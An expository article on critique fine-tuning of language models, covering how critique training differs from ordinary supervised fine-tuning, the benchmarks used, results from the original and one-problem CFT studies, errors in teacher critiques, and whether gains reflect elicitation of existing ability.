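# Training language models on critiques of answers

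## What is the difference between training on answers and training on critiques?

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a language model to reproduce good answers to questions. Critique training is a group of fine-tuning methods that also use critiques, which are accounts of what is right or wrong in a given answer, often with a verdict and a correction. Some methods train the model to write critiques, while others give it a critique and train it to write a better answer. Much of the research uses school and competition mathematics because a program can check the final answers.

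### How a language model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. At each position, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next more likely. They try to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and falls to 0.11 when it is 0.9.

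Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, while an instruct model, which has been tuned to follow instructions, replies that the capital is Paris.

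Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step after pretraining. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of texts that the developer wants the model to reproduce. When those texts are pairs of an instruction and a good response, SFT is usually called instruction tuning. According to Lambert, instruction tuning sets grew from about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to about a million for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024.

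One detail of SFT matters a great deal for critiques. Pretraining counts the loss on every token, but in instruction tuning developers normally mask the prompt, so that only the response counts. The formula in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction-tuning data, amounts to this:

$$L = -\sum_j w_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad w_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \text{ is in the target} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

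Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The model still conditions on the masked tokens when predicting later ones, but its predictions of the masked tokens don't count toward the loss. Weights of zero and one are a convention, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes adjustable weights for prompt and response instead, on the grounds that a model with no training signal from prompts may perform poorly on unfamiliar ones.

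The target texts can come from people or from another model. In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) supplies text for training a weaker one (the student). Standard distillation is off-policy, which means the student trains on fixed teacher texts, regardless of what it would have written itself. On-policy distillation uses outputs that the student has produced, as Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*. Training on critiques can fall between the two, because a teacher may write the critique of an answer that the student wrote.

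Preference learning, which often comes up alongside critique training, uses judgements of which of two responses is better. In its classic form, developers train a reward model on those judgements to score responses. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned score with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that preference tuning teaches a model taste, as scored by a learned judge, while RLVR teaches it judgement, as checked by a program.

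These methods differ in how much they convey about a mistake. SFT on good answers shows the model no mistakes. A preference pair includes a worse response, but the label records only that it was worse. RLVR likewise records only that a response failed the check. A critique can identify the faulty step and explain what is wrong with it, and critique training is used in the hope that this extra information is useful.

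### Four kinds of training record

Suppose a jacket costs €80, and a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price. What does the customer pay? The discount leaves €60 and the tax adds €6, so the customer pays €66. A tempting mistake is to combine the two percentages into a single 15% discount, which gives €68. This problem can yield four different training records.

| Record | Input (no weight in the loss) | Target (full weight in the loss) |
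|---|---|---|
| Question → answer | The jacket question | "25% off €80 leaves €60. Tax on €60 is €6. The customer pays €66." |
| Question and answer → critique | The question, with the answer "25% off and 10% on make 15% off, so €68." | "The percentages apply to different amounts. The tax falls on €60, not €80. Conclusion: wrong." |
| Question, answer and critique → refinement | The question, the €68 answer and the critique of it | "25% off €80 leaves €60. Tax on €60 is €6. The customer pays €66." |
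| Question and answer → critique, then correction | The question and the €68 answer | The critique, followed by the €66 solution |

Training on question-answer pairs is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The loss covers only the tokens of the answer, here the €66 solution. The model does the same task in deployment, where it receives a question and writes an answer.

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) make the critique the training target, a method they call critique fine-tuning (CFT). The input contains a noisy answer, meaning an unchecked one that may be right or wrong. If the record had contained the €66 solution, the target would have been a critique approving it. Only the critique's tokens count toward the loss. Masking matters more here than in ordinary SFT, because if the noisy answer counted too, the developer would be training the model to write €68. Wang and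 colleagues use the finished model as a solver, which gets only the question and has to answer it, rather than in the more obvious role of a critic, which takes a question with an answer and returns a judgement.

In critique-conditioned training, the critique is part of the input. The target is a refinement, a new answer written with the earlier answer and its critique in view, and the loss is computed only on the refinement. In the version by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, the student drafts an answer, and the teacher criticises the draft and then writes the refinement. At deployment, the student receives only the question and answers it in a single pass. Its output has the same form as in training, but it no longer has a draft and critique to work from. One could also use such a model to revise answers, with a person or another model supplying the critique.

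The remaining format asks for a critique and then a correction, and the loss counts both. It is less of a separate invention than it looks. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the noisy answer, $c$ for the critique and $a$ for the corrected answer. The product rule of probability then gives

$$\log p(c, a \mid x, y) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(a \mid x, y, c).$$

CFT trains the first term on the right and critique-conditioned training trains the second, so the loss for a record of this kind is the sum of the two losses. Averaging the loss over tokens gives the longer text more weight, but the two terms stay the same. The natural use is repair, where the model receives a question with a draft and returns a critique and a better answer. The model may write the draft itself, which requires a second pass. In practice, this kind of training isn't sharply distinct from CFT, because a critique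 often includes the right calculation. For example, the critique in the table would already contain a correction if it included "which makes €66".

### Training on one task, testing on another

CFT raises $p(c \mid x, y)$, the probability of a good critique given a question and an answer. Every question in CFT comes with an answer, and no part of the loss measures whether the model can solve a problem from the question alone. In principle, a model could lower its loss on the jacket record by learning to spot wrongly combined percentages, even if it couldn't work out the jacket's price unaided. Yet the headline results for CFT are scores on the usual test, in which the model must write a correct answer given only the question.

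Some carry-over from critiquing to solving would be unsurprising. The same parameters produce both critiques and solutions, so a change that improves one may improve the other. A critic that rejects €68 may have to work out the correct answer, €66. Where the critique spells out the right step, the model is also trained to write part of a solution, though always after seeing someone else's attempt.

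The base model may also have been able to solve such problems already, and needed only a little training to bring that ability out. This is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching a new ability. Lambert gives the example of OLMoE, a small open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its developers changed little besides the training that follows pretraining. He expects the elicitation view to hold mainly for light training recipes. CFT on 50,000 examples is a light recipe, so elicitation is a serious possibility here.

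A model trained only on critiques may keep writing them, even when a user asks a question and gives no answer to critique. This is format drift, the tendency of a trained model to write in the form of its training targets when the user wants another form. Critique-conditioned training is less prone to it because its targets are answers, but the model never practises answering without a draft and a critique.

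### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from five mathematics and science tests and one test of instruction following. The right-hand column shows how much one more correct item changes the score.

| Test | Content | Items | One item, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | School competition mathematics, mixed difficulty | 500 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard competition problems for selected school students | 30 | 3.3 |
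| AMC23 | Competition problems, generally easier than AIME | 40 | 2.5 |
| OlympiadBench (common subset) | Olympiad-level problems | 675 | 0.15 |
| Minerva-Math | Undergraduate science and mathematics | 272 | 0.4 |
| IFEval | Prompts with checkable instructions | 541 | 0.2 |

MATH-500 is a subset of the MATH dataset, which has 12,500 competition problems that *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) grades from level 1 to level 5. The original test set had 5,000 problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved 4,500 of them into their training data and kept 500 for evaluation. Other researchers then began using those 500 problems as a separate test.

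*Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as a selective contest for school students in which each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Lucky guesses are therefore rare, and grading is trivial. The 2024 set combines that year's two exams, and some studies also use the 2025 exams. AMC23 comes from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. The usual version has 40 problems from the AMC 12A and 12B exams, according to *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), but *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses 83 problems under the same name. AMC23 scores from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

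*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,476 problems in mathematics and physics, three quarters of them in Chinese and more than half with images. Studies of text-only models commonly use a subset, which has 675 problems in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025). Minerva-Math, despite its name, includes solid-state chemistry and special relativity. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) took its 272 problems from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's online course materials; 191 have numerical answers and 81 have symbolic ones.

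IFEval measures whether a response obeys explicit instructions about its form and content. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, chose 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a minimum word count, a ban on commas or a required data format. This makes IFEval a natural test for format drift. Strict scoring checks the response as written, while loose scoring also accepts a response that passes after, say, its first line or bold type is removed. Either method can report the share of prompts for which every instruction was followed or the share of individual instructions followed. Under strict scoring, GPT-4's responses in 2023 scored 77% by prompt and 84% by instruction, so comparisons between papers need to use the same score.

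Scores on small tests are noisy. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on AIME 2024 and AMC23. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, but averaging does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. If one treats the questions as a random sample of similar problems, a score of 20% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, against 1.8 points for a score of 80% on 500 questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so a three-point gain in a single run may reflect only one more correct answer.

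A separate problem, which more runs cannot fix, is that some AIME 2024 problems were already in models' pretraining data. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, reports that some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory.

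## How does critique fine-tuning work, and what did the first experiments find?

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) changes the training data but not the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, using critiques of 50,000 unchecked answers. Models trained only on these critiques solved more mathematics problems than models trained on answers.

### Making the records

The questions and answers came from WebInstruct, a collection introduced in *MAmmoTH2* (2024). Its developers searched web text for relevant documents, extracted 10 million question-answer pairs, and used open models to refine them. About 65% of WebInstruct is mathematics, and the rest includes business, physics, chemistry and the humanities. Nobody checked the answers, and many are wrong.

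Wang and colleagues sampled 50,000 pairs and sent them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a short prompt. It presented the answer as a student's work and asked for a brief explanation of whether it was correct, followed by a verdict of "right" or "wrong". In one example, the question is how mitosis, or ordinary cell division, helps to maintain life. The web answer correctly lists growth and tissue repair but wrongly adds the production of eggs and sperm. GPT-4o accepted most of the answer, pointed out that eggs and sperm come from a different process, meiosis, and gave the verdict "wrong". An answer with one false claim therefore gets the same verdict as one that is entirely false, and only the explanation distinguishes them.

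GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct. Wang and colleagues also put the error rate of these answers at over 50%, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. Either way, the set contains many right and many wrong answers, so a model can't do well on it by judging every answer correct.

For a question $x$, a noisy answer $y$ and a critique $c$, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \log p_\theta(c \mid x, y) = \max_\theta \sum_t \log p_\theta(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t}),$$

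where $c_t$ is the critique's token at position $t$. Every token has the same weight, and the verdict takes up only a few at the end, so nearly all of the training signal comes from the explanation before it.

Wang and colleagues made one pass over the data in batches of 512 records, updating the model's parameters only about 98 times. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first tenth of training and then fell gradually. They saved copies of the model during training and kept the one that scored best on MATH-500, which somewhat weakens the evaluation. For testing, they prompted the model to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

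### The three controls

Training on answers might improve a model as much as training on critiques. To test whether the critiques themselves help, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on three sets of 50,000 question-answer pairs.

The first set contained the original WebInstruct answers, including the mistakes. The second contained WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. The third contained new answers that GPT-4o wrote to the questions in the original set.

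The most informative control trains on answers written by GPT-4o. It uses the same questions, teacher and number of records as CFT, and the main difference is that GPT-4o wrote solutions instead of critiques. If CFT worked only because GPT-4o's text is better than text from the web, training on its solutions should help too.

The "verified" answers are a looser match for the CFT set. Wang and colleagues had to draw on more of WebInstruct to find 50,000 answers that passed, so the questions differ. GPT-4o also verified the answers using the critique prompt, so wrong answers it missed could stay in the set.

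### Results on mathematics tests

Wang and colleagues trained three base models with about seven billion parameters each. DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extra pretraining on mathematics, while Qwen2.5-7B is a general model. The scores below are averages over MATH, Minerva-Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC23 and GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT on original answers | SFT on verified answers | SFT on GPT-4o answers | CFT |
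|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

CFT had the highest average for all three models. It beat the best control by 3.5 points on DeepSeek-Math-7B, 10.4 on Qwen2.5-7B and 6.7 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. CFT's average on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is 57.1 in the revised version of the paper. It was 56.0 in the first version because the scores on MATH (79.4, later 80.2) and Minerva-Math (36.8, later 42.3) were lower.

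Training on the original answers made every model worse. Qwen2.5-7B's average score fell by 17 points, and its GSM8K score fell from 85.4 to 59.5. CFT with the same noisy answers raised the model's average by 11 points. An important reason for the difference is that masking keeps those answers out of the loss.

Some of the controls were weak, though, which makes CFT look better. Even training on GPT-4o's answers left Qwen2.5-7B slightly below its starting point, with a drop from 49.8 to 45.5 on MATH. A much stronger model's solutions would not normally make a student worse at school mathematics. Wang and colleagues observe that SFT can harm models with heavy pretraining on reasoning unless the data is very clean, so a better SFT recipe might have closed part of the 10.4-point gap. The result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more convincing, because GPT-4o's answers raised that model's average by more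 than 12 points and CFT still did better.

CFT's lead does not depend on AIME 2024, the smallest test, where it tied with the best control for two of the models and solved one more problem for the third. On Qwen2.5-7B, it led the best control by 9.6 points on MATH, 9.5 on Minerva-Math and 11.4 on GSM8K, all of which have hundreds of problems or more. The GSM8K lead is large partly because the controls scored well below the untrained model, which CFT beat by 3.4 points.

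On their project page, Wang and colleagues compare a CFT model's answer with an SFT model's answer to the same problem. It asks for the area of a pentagon made up of a right triangle, with legs of 3 and 4, and the square on its longest side. Both models found that the square's area was 25 and the triangle's was 6. The CFT model correctly added them to get 31, while the SFT model subtracted and got 19. A hand-picked example can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a model trained on critiques can write an ordinary solution.

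### Comparisons with heavier training

Wang and colleagues also compared their CFT model with models that other developers had trained on far more data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba tuned from the same base model on 2.5 million examples, averaged 44.6 on seven mathematics and science tests. The CFT model averaged 48.0 after training on 50,000 examples.

More than 80% of the CFT model's total lead came from three tests that go beyond competition mathematics: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and TheoremQA (questions that require a theorem). Alibaba's tuning had barely changed the base model's scores on those three. Alibaba's model was ahead on MATH, by 83.6 to 79.4, and the two were level on OlympiadBench. WebInstruct covers more subjects than the usual mathematics sets, and this comparison doesn't include a model trained on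 WebInstruct answers. Some of the gain that Wang and colleagues attribute to the critiques may therefore come from the broader questions.

A smaller experiment applied CFT to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. After training on 4,000 records, the model's score rose from 49.5 to 52.5 on GPQA and from 44.6 to 48.1 on TheoremQA, and it solved two more of the 40 problems on AMC23. These gains are modest, and the experiment had no SFT control on the same questions.

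The boldest efficiency claim, made on Wang and colleagues' project page, is that CFT needs 144 times less computation than SimpleRL, a model trained with RLVR from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They report that CFT took 8 hours of computing time on an H100, a chip widely used for training AI models, while SimpleRL took 1,152. CFT averaged 50.2 and SimpleRL 50.9. Both averages leave out GSM8K, which is why CFT's is below 57.1.

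The 8 hours cover only training the student. Before that, GPT-4o had to write a critique for each of 50,000 question-answer pairs. That probably took much less compute than a thousand H100 hours, so CFT would most likely still use less compute in a full count, but by a factor smaller than 144.

RLVR needs problems with known answers, while CFT can use questions without them but needs a teacher that can judge answers. Here the teacher was a much larger proprietary model. CFT therefore suits a developer who wants to improve a small model and has access to a better one. The comparison is of little use to a developer whose model is already among the strongest.

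Even so, the student did not simply take on the teacher's level. The CFT model scored 67.5 on AMC23 and 20.0 on AIME 2024, while Wang and colleagues list an earlier release of GPT-4o at 47.5 and 9.3. The control trained on GPT-4o's answers also beat those GPT-4o scores on both tests, so the effect is not specific to critiques. This pattern fits the elicitation view.

### Changing the teacher, the answers and the critiques

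Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one ingredient changed at a time.

| Training data for CFT | Average |
|---|---|
| WebInstruct answers, GPT-4o critiques | 57.1 |
| Short critiques | 55.2 |
| The student's own answers | 55.1 |
| Critiques by GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |
| MetaMathQA questions and answers | 52.8 |
| NuminaMath questions and answers | 52.8 |

Critiques may be longer than plain answers, in which case CFT gives the model more text to learn from in the same number of records. With shorter critiques, CFT scored only 1.9 points lower and was still 4.8 points above SFT on GPT-4o's answers, so length can explain at most part of its lead.

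In another run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the answers itself and GPT-4o criticised them. The average score fell by 2 points, so critiques of the student's own mistakes were no more useful to it than critiques of mistakes from the web. Wang and colleagues suggest that the student's answers were sometimes too poor to learn from, whereas larger models had refined the WebInstruct answers. The drop is small enough that a developer can start with only questions and have the student write the answers.

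Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, as the writer of the critiques lowered the score by 5.1 points to 52.0. Wang and colleagues stress that this is still far above the 40.4 for SFT on verified answers. However, SFT on GPT-4o's own answers reached 50.4, so the weaker teacher's critiques were only slightly more useful than the stronger teacher's solutions. Without a comparison to SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers, one can't tell how much of CFT's advantage remains when the teacher is weaker.

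The other datasets test whether CFT depends on WebInstruct. MetaMathQA derives its problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, while NuminaMath also includes competition problems. Both have better answers than WebInstruct, as the SFT results show. Training on the original answers gave an average of 37.5 with MetaMathQA, 47.3 with NuminaMath and 35.1 with WebInstruct. Under CFT, WebInstruct gave the highest average. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a good deal from critiques of imperfect answers. However, WebInstruct also covers more subjects, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that broader coverage from the effect of the number of mistakes.

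With NuminaMath as the training data, CFT beat SFT by an average of 5.5 points, but nearly four fifths of that gain came from solving only nine more problems, four on AIME and five on AMC. CFT led by 3.4 points on MATH, 2.2 on Minerva-Math, and less than one point on both GSM8K and OlympiadBench. It also had the advantage of training on text from GPT-4o, while the SFT model trained on NuminaMath's own answers. The benefit of critiques may be quite small when the existing answers are good.

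### A critique that approves a wrong answer

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) trains a model to reproduce whatever the teacher wrote, including the teacher's mistakes. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models on 600 critiques of different answers to one problem. The one example training record they print in full contains an incorrect critique.

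In the problem, the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area $A$ and to the cube of the wind's velocity $V$, so $P = kAV^3$ for some constant $k$. When the wind blows at 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet of sail is 4 pounds. How fast is the wind when the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds?

The solution in the record starts well. It uses the known case to find the constant,

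$$4 = k \times 2 \times 8^3 = 1024k, \qquad k = \frac{1}{256},$$

and then puts the constant into the new case:

$$32 = \frac{1}{256} \times 4 \times V^3, \qquad V^3 = 2048.$$

All of this is correct up to the last step, which gives the cube root of 2048 as 12. But $12^3$ is 1,728, and the true value of $V$ is about 12.7.

The prompt for this dataset asked the teacher to identify the key concepts, check every step, and correct any errors. The teacher listed the concepts and then marked each step correct, including the cube root. As a final check, it put $V = 12$ back into the formula and arrived at

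$$P = \frac{1728 \times 4}{256}.$$

This was a good check because the division gives 27 instead of the required 32, which exposes the error. But the teacher wrote that the result was 32, called the solution completely correct and gave the verdict "right".

Training on this record makes the model more likely to write "32" after that fraction and to approve the answer 12. The target also contains several correct lines, such as the value of $k$, and the loss gives their tokens the same weight.

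Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* and pointed out that the dataset's official answer of 12.8 is slightly off. An answer of 12 is wrong whether it is compared with the official answer or the correct one. They also sampled 128 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before any training, and 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70. This small model, one of the students in the single-problem CFT experiments, could often solve the problem already, and this record trained it to approve a wrong answer.

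The record appears to have passed a quality check. Wang, Nie and colleagues had ten models write ten answers each, then had seven teacher models critique every answer, producing 700 critiques. They removed 43 as incorrect or inconsistent, then dropped the longest and shortest to reach 600. They don't say which teacher wrote the printed critique. The seven include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o made the mistake.

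### How often teachers make mistakes

Wang and colleagues checked the original dataset by reading 50 randomly chosen WebInstruct critiques by GPT-4o, and found errors or inaccurate feedback in about 20%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%. At 20%, the full set would contain 10,000 flawed critiques.

Some of the errors are false alarms. In one case, the question asked what was wrong with an attempted proof about random points on a high-dimensional sphere, and the answer correctly explained that the proof picked its points in the wrong way. GPT-4o gave much the same explanation in its critique but then marked the answer wrong.

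GPT-4o also approved wrong answers. In a second printed case, the task is to find the roots of

$$\frac{43x^2}{5} + 5x + \frac{28}{5}.$$

The web answer is $(-5 \pm i\sqrt{4191})/86$, but its working gives $4ac$ as 238 when the correct value is 192.64. GPT-4o repeated this error and got $\sqrt{213}$ instead of $\sqrt{4191}$. It then multiplied by an unexplained $\sqrt{19.67}$ to reach $\sqrt{4191}$ and concluded that the answer "must be correct". As in the wind problem, the teacher could see the proposed answer and produced a calculation that agreed with it.

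Wang and colleagues add a correction of their own, $(-25 \pm 5i\sqrt{213})/86$, which is also wrong because it keeps the slip. Multiplying the polynomial by 5 gives $43x^2 + 25x + 28$, whose roots are

$$x = \frac{-25 \pm i\sqrt{4191}}{86}.$$

The only error in the web answer was therefore the −5, which should have been −25. If the people who checked the critiques missed an error in a case they chose to print, they may have missed others, so the 20% estimate may be too low.

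These mistakes also affect the figure of 56% correct answers and the selection of "verified" answers for SFT, since both depend on GPT-4o's verdicts. An answer like the one about the polynomial could have been included in that control as a verified solution.

*Critique-RL* (2025), a later paper on training critics by reinforcement learning, reports much higher critique quality, but only for 600 critiques that had helped a model correct a wrong answer. GPT-4o, given the reference solutions, judged that 96.2% of them reached the correct verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality. This sample favors good critiques, so these figures aren't comparable with the 20% figure above. They imply that about 23 critiques had the wrong verdict, but the model still corrected its answer.

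Lan, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* that fine-tuning on one model's flawed critiques limits the trained model and passes the errors on to it. They propose combining feedback from several models. They are training critics, and a critic that has learned to approve wrong answers like 12 will judge answers badly. Wang and colleagues use the CFT model as a solver, which never has to give a verdict, and its scores rose despite the flawed critiques.

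The lower score with GPT-4o-mini suggests that the quality of the critiques still matters for a solver. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of errors, since GPT-4o-mini's critiques may also be less detailed or less clear. A more direct test would be to correct the flawed critiques and train the same model again. Wang and colleagues recommend improving the critiques, using either human experts or automatic checks with several models or formal mathematical tools.

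## Do the gains come from the critiques or from what the base model already knew?

A language model became much better at undergraduate science problems after training on the 600 critiques of the wind problem. Those critiques contain almost none of the science it needed, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining. CFT in general may therefore mainly bring out abilities a model already has and teach it very little.

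### Training on one problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues trained each student model repeatedly on the same 600 critiques, which seven teacher models had written about solutions by ten other models. They saved a copy of the student only every ten updates. Each update used a batch of 512 records, so ten updates went through the whole set about eight times.

Their evaluation was more careful than the first CFT study's. They chose among the saved copies using 500 MATH problems outside MATH-500. They ran AMC23 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams 32 times each and averaged the scores. The figures below are averages over those three exams plus MATH-500, Minerva-Math and OlympiadBench.

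| Student | Before | SFT, one problem | SFT, 40,900 problems | RLVR, one problem | CFT, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | – | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |

CFT raised the scores of all four models, while SFT on one problem lowered them. CFT also did about as well as RLVR with much less training compute. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CFT took 5 GPU-hours, while RLVR took more than 120 to reach a similar score on MATH-500.

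CFT's two-point lead over RLVR on that model comes entirely from Minerva-Math, where CFT scored 40.4 and RLVR scored 27.9. On the other five tests, CFT averaged 42.5 and RLVR 42.6. The RLVR scores are also those Wang, Yang and colleagues had published for their own models, so a small difference between the two methods means little.

The gap between CFT and SFT on one problem is much larger, at 19 points, but it probably exaggerates the value of critiques. For the SFT set, the same seven teachers wrote solutions to the wind problem, and Wang, Nie and colleagues kept 600 that matched the official answer, so every record has the same input and final answer. The CFT set has up to 100 different inputs, and its critiques respond to different attempts. A model trained on one question thousands of times may just learn to repeat the solution.

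The starting score of 27.3 is also in doubt. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same untrained model with sampling settings tuned for it and got higher scores. Wang, Nie and colleagues report the average of these scores as 32.2, which reduces CFT's gain from 14.9 points to 10.0. They seem to have used the 1.5B model's OlympiadBench score of 26.0 by mistake. With the 7B model's score of 29.0, the average is 32.7 and the gain is 9.5. More than a third of the original gain depends on which test of the untrained model is used. The CFT model was not tested with settings tuned for it, though, so its true gain could be larger than 9.5.

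### Does the choice of problem matter?

Wang, Nie and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other problems. To measure each problem's difficulty, they had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt it 100 times and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, grade the attempts.

| Problem | Student's score on it (of 100) | Average after CFT |
|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure on a sail | 49 | 42.2 |
| Common divisors of 9,240 and 13,860 | 93 | 37.9 |
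| A circle through three points, cut by a line | 83 | 38.7 |
| The 2,023rd derivative of $xe^x$ | 10 | 36.3 |
| All four together | 58.8 | 40.1 |

They conclude that problems of moderate difficulty work best because they give a good mix of right and wrong solutions to critique. This is plausible, but it rests on one problem of that difficulty. The difficulty scores also measure how hard the problems were for the student, while the critiqued solutions came from ten other models. Those models had all had further training, so they probably made fewer mistakes than the student.

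The similarity between the results is more striking than the differences. Even the least useful problem raised the average score by nine points, and adding the other three problems to the wind problem did not help.

Using solutions from ten models instead of one raised the average score after CFT by about four points. The average was 42.2 with ten solvers, compared with 37.6 when all 100 solutions to the wind problem came from Phi-4-reasoning-plus and 38.7 when they all came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Wang, Nie and colleagues argue that ten solvers make a wider range of mistakes, which leads to more useful critiques. More varied solutions could also help by making the training data less repetitive.

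They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on single problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These include answering questions about causes, working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and calculating with dates and times.

| Trained on one problem about | Causes | Pronouns | Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Causes | 41.5 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| Pronouns | 34.5 | 24.2 | 2.5 |
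| Times | 37.0 | 28.3 | 14.0 |

On each task, SFT on a problem from that task gained no more than 4.2 points, so CFT's advantage isn't confined to mathematics. But the model trained on critiques of a time problem did better on pronouns than the one trained on critiques of a pronoun problem. It can't have learned about pronouns from a calculation with times, so the training more likely had a general effect, such as making the model reason for longer or finish with a usable answer. All the students in the logic experiments were Qwen models, so these results don't show whether other model families would benefit.

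### Four explanations

At least four things could produce gains like these, and more than one may be at work.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Elicitation: the base model could already solve the problems | The content of the training data matters little, different methods reach similar scores, and models that have already been tuned gain little |
| Hidden distillation: the critiques contain the teacher's solutions | SFT on the same teacher's solutions works about as well |
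| Measurement: the tests flatter the trained model or underrate the untrained one | The gain shrinks under more careful testing |
| Studying errors: critiques teach the model what goes wrong | Accurate critiques of varied mistakes work best, in every model family, and the model gets better at spotting errors |

Flaws in measurement explain part of the gain but not all of it. In the first study, Wang, Yue and Chen used MATH-500 to choose each model's best checkpoint, then reported scores on the same kind of problem, and they ran the small tests only once. The one-problem study avoided both faults and still found a gain of at least 9.5 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first study's comparison with SFT is also more reliable than its absolute scores, because the SFT checkpoints were chosen the same way.

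### Which models improve?

In the one-problem study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 14.9 points by the authors' own measurement and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 4.2. The Llama model was also smaller, and its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions, so the gap alone doesn't show that CFT depends on something peculiar to Qwen.

Results from other models suggest that earlier tuning matters more than family. DeepSeek-Math-7B, a base model from another developer, gained 7.2 points in the first CFT study. The main outside tests of CFT come from Kapusuzoglu and colleagues, who tried it on two models that had already been tuned, using 100,000 WebInstruct questions. On five mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 41.3 to 41.5. S1.1-3B, a Qwen-family model that had already been trained on worked reasoning, fell from 39.7 to 38.9. (Its printed starting average is 35.4, but the five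 scores beside it average 39.7.)

Wang, Nie and colleagues acknowledge much the same limit. Their method gave mixed results on models that already reasoned well. This would be expected if CFT works by bringing out what the base model already knew, since earlier tuning would already have brought out much of it.

However, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used batches of 64, so their models went through more than 1,500 updates, instead of about 98 in the original recipe. They also found that CFT was sensitive to the learning rate. In one comparison, its average score fell from 39.3 to 30.1 when they raised the rate from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate used in both CFT studies. And they were comparing CFT with their own method, so they had less reason to look for CFT's best settings.

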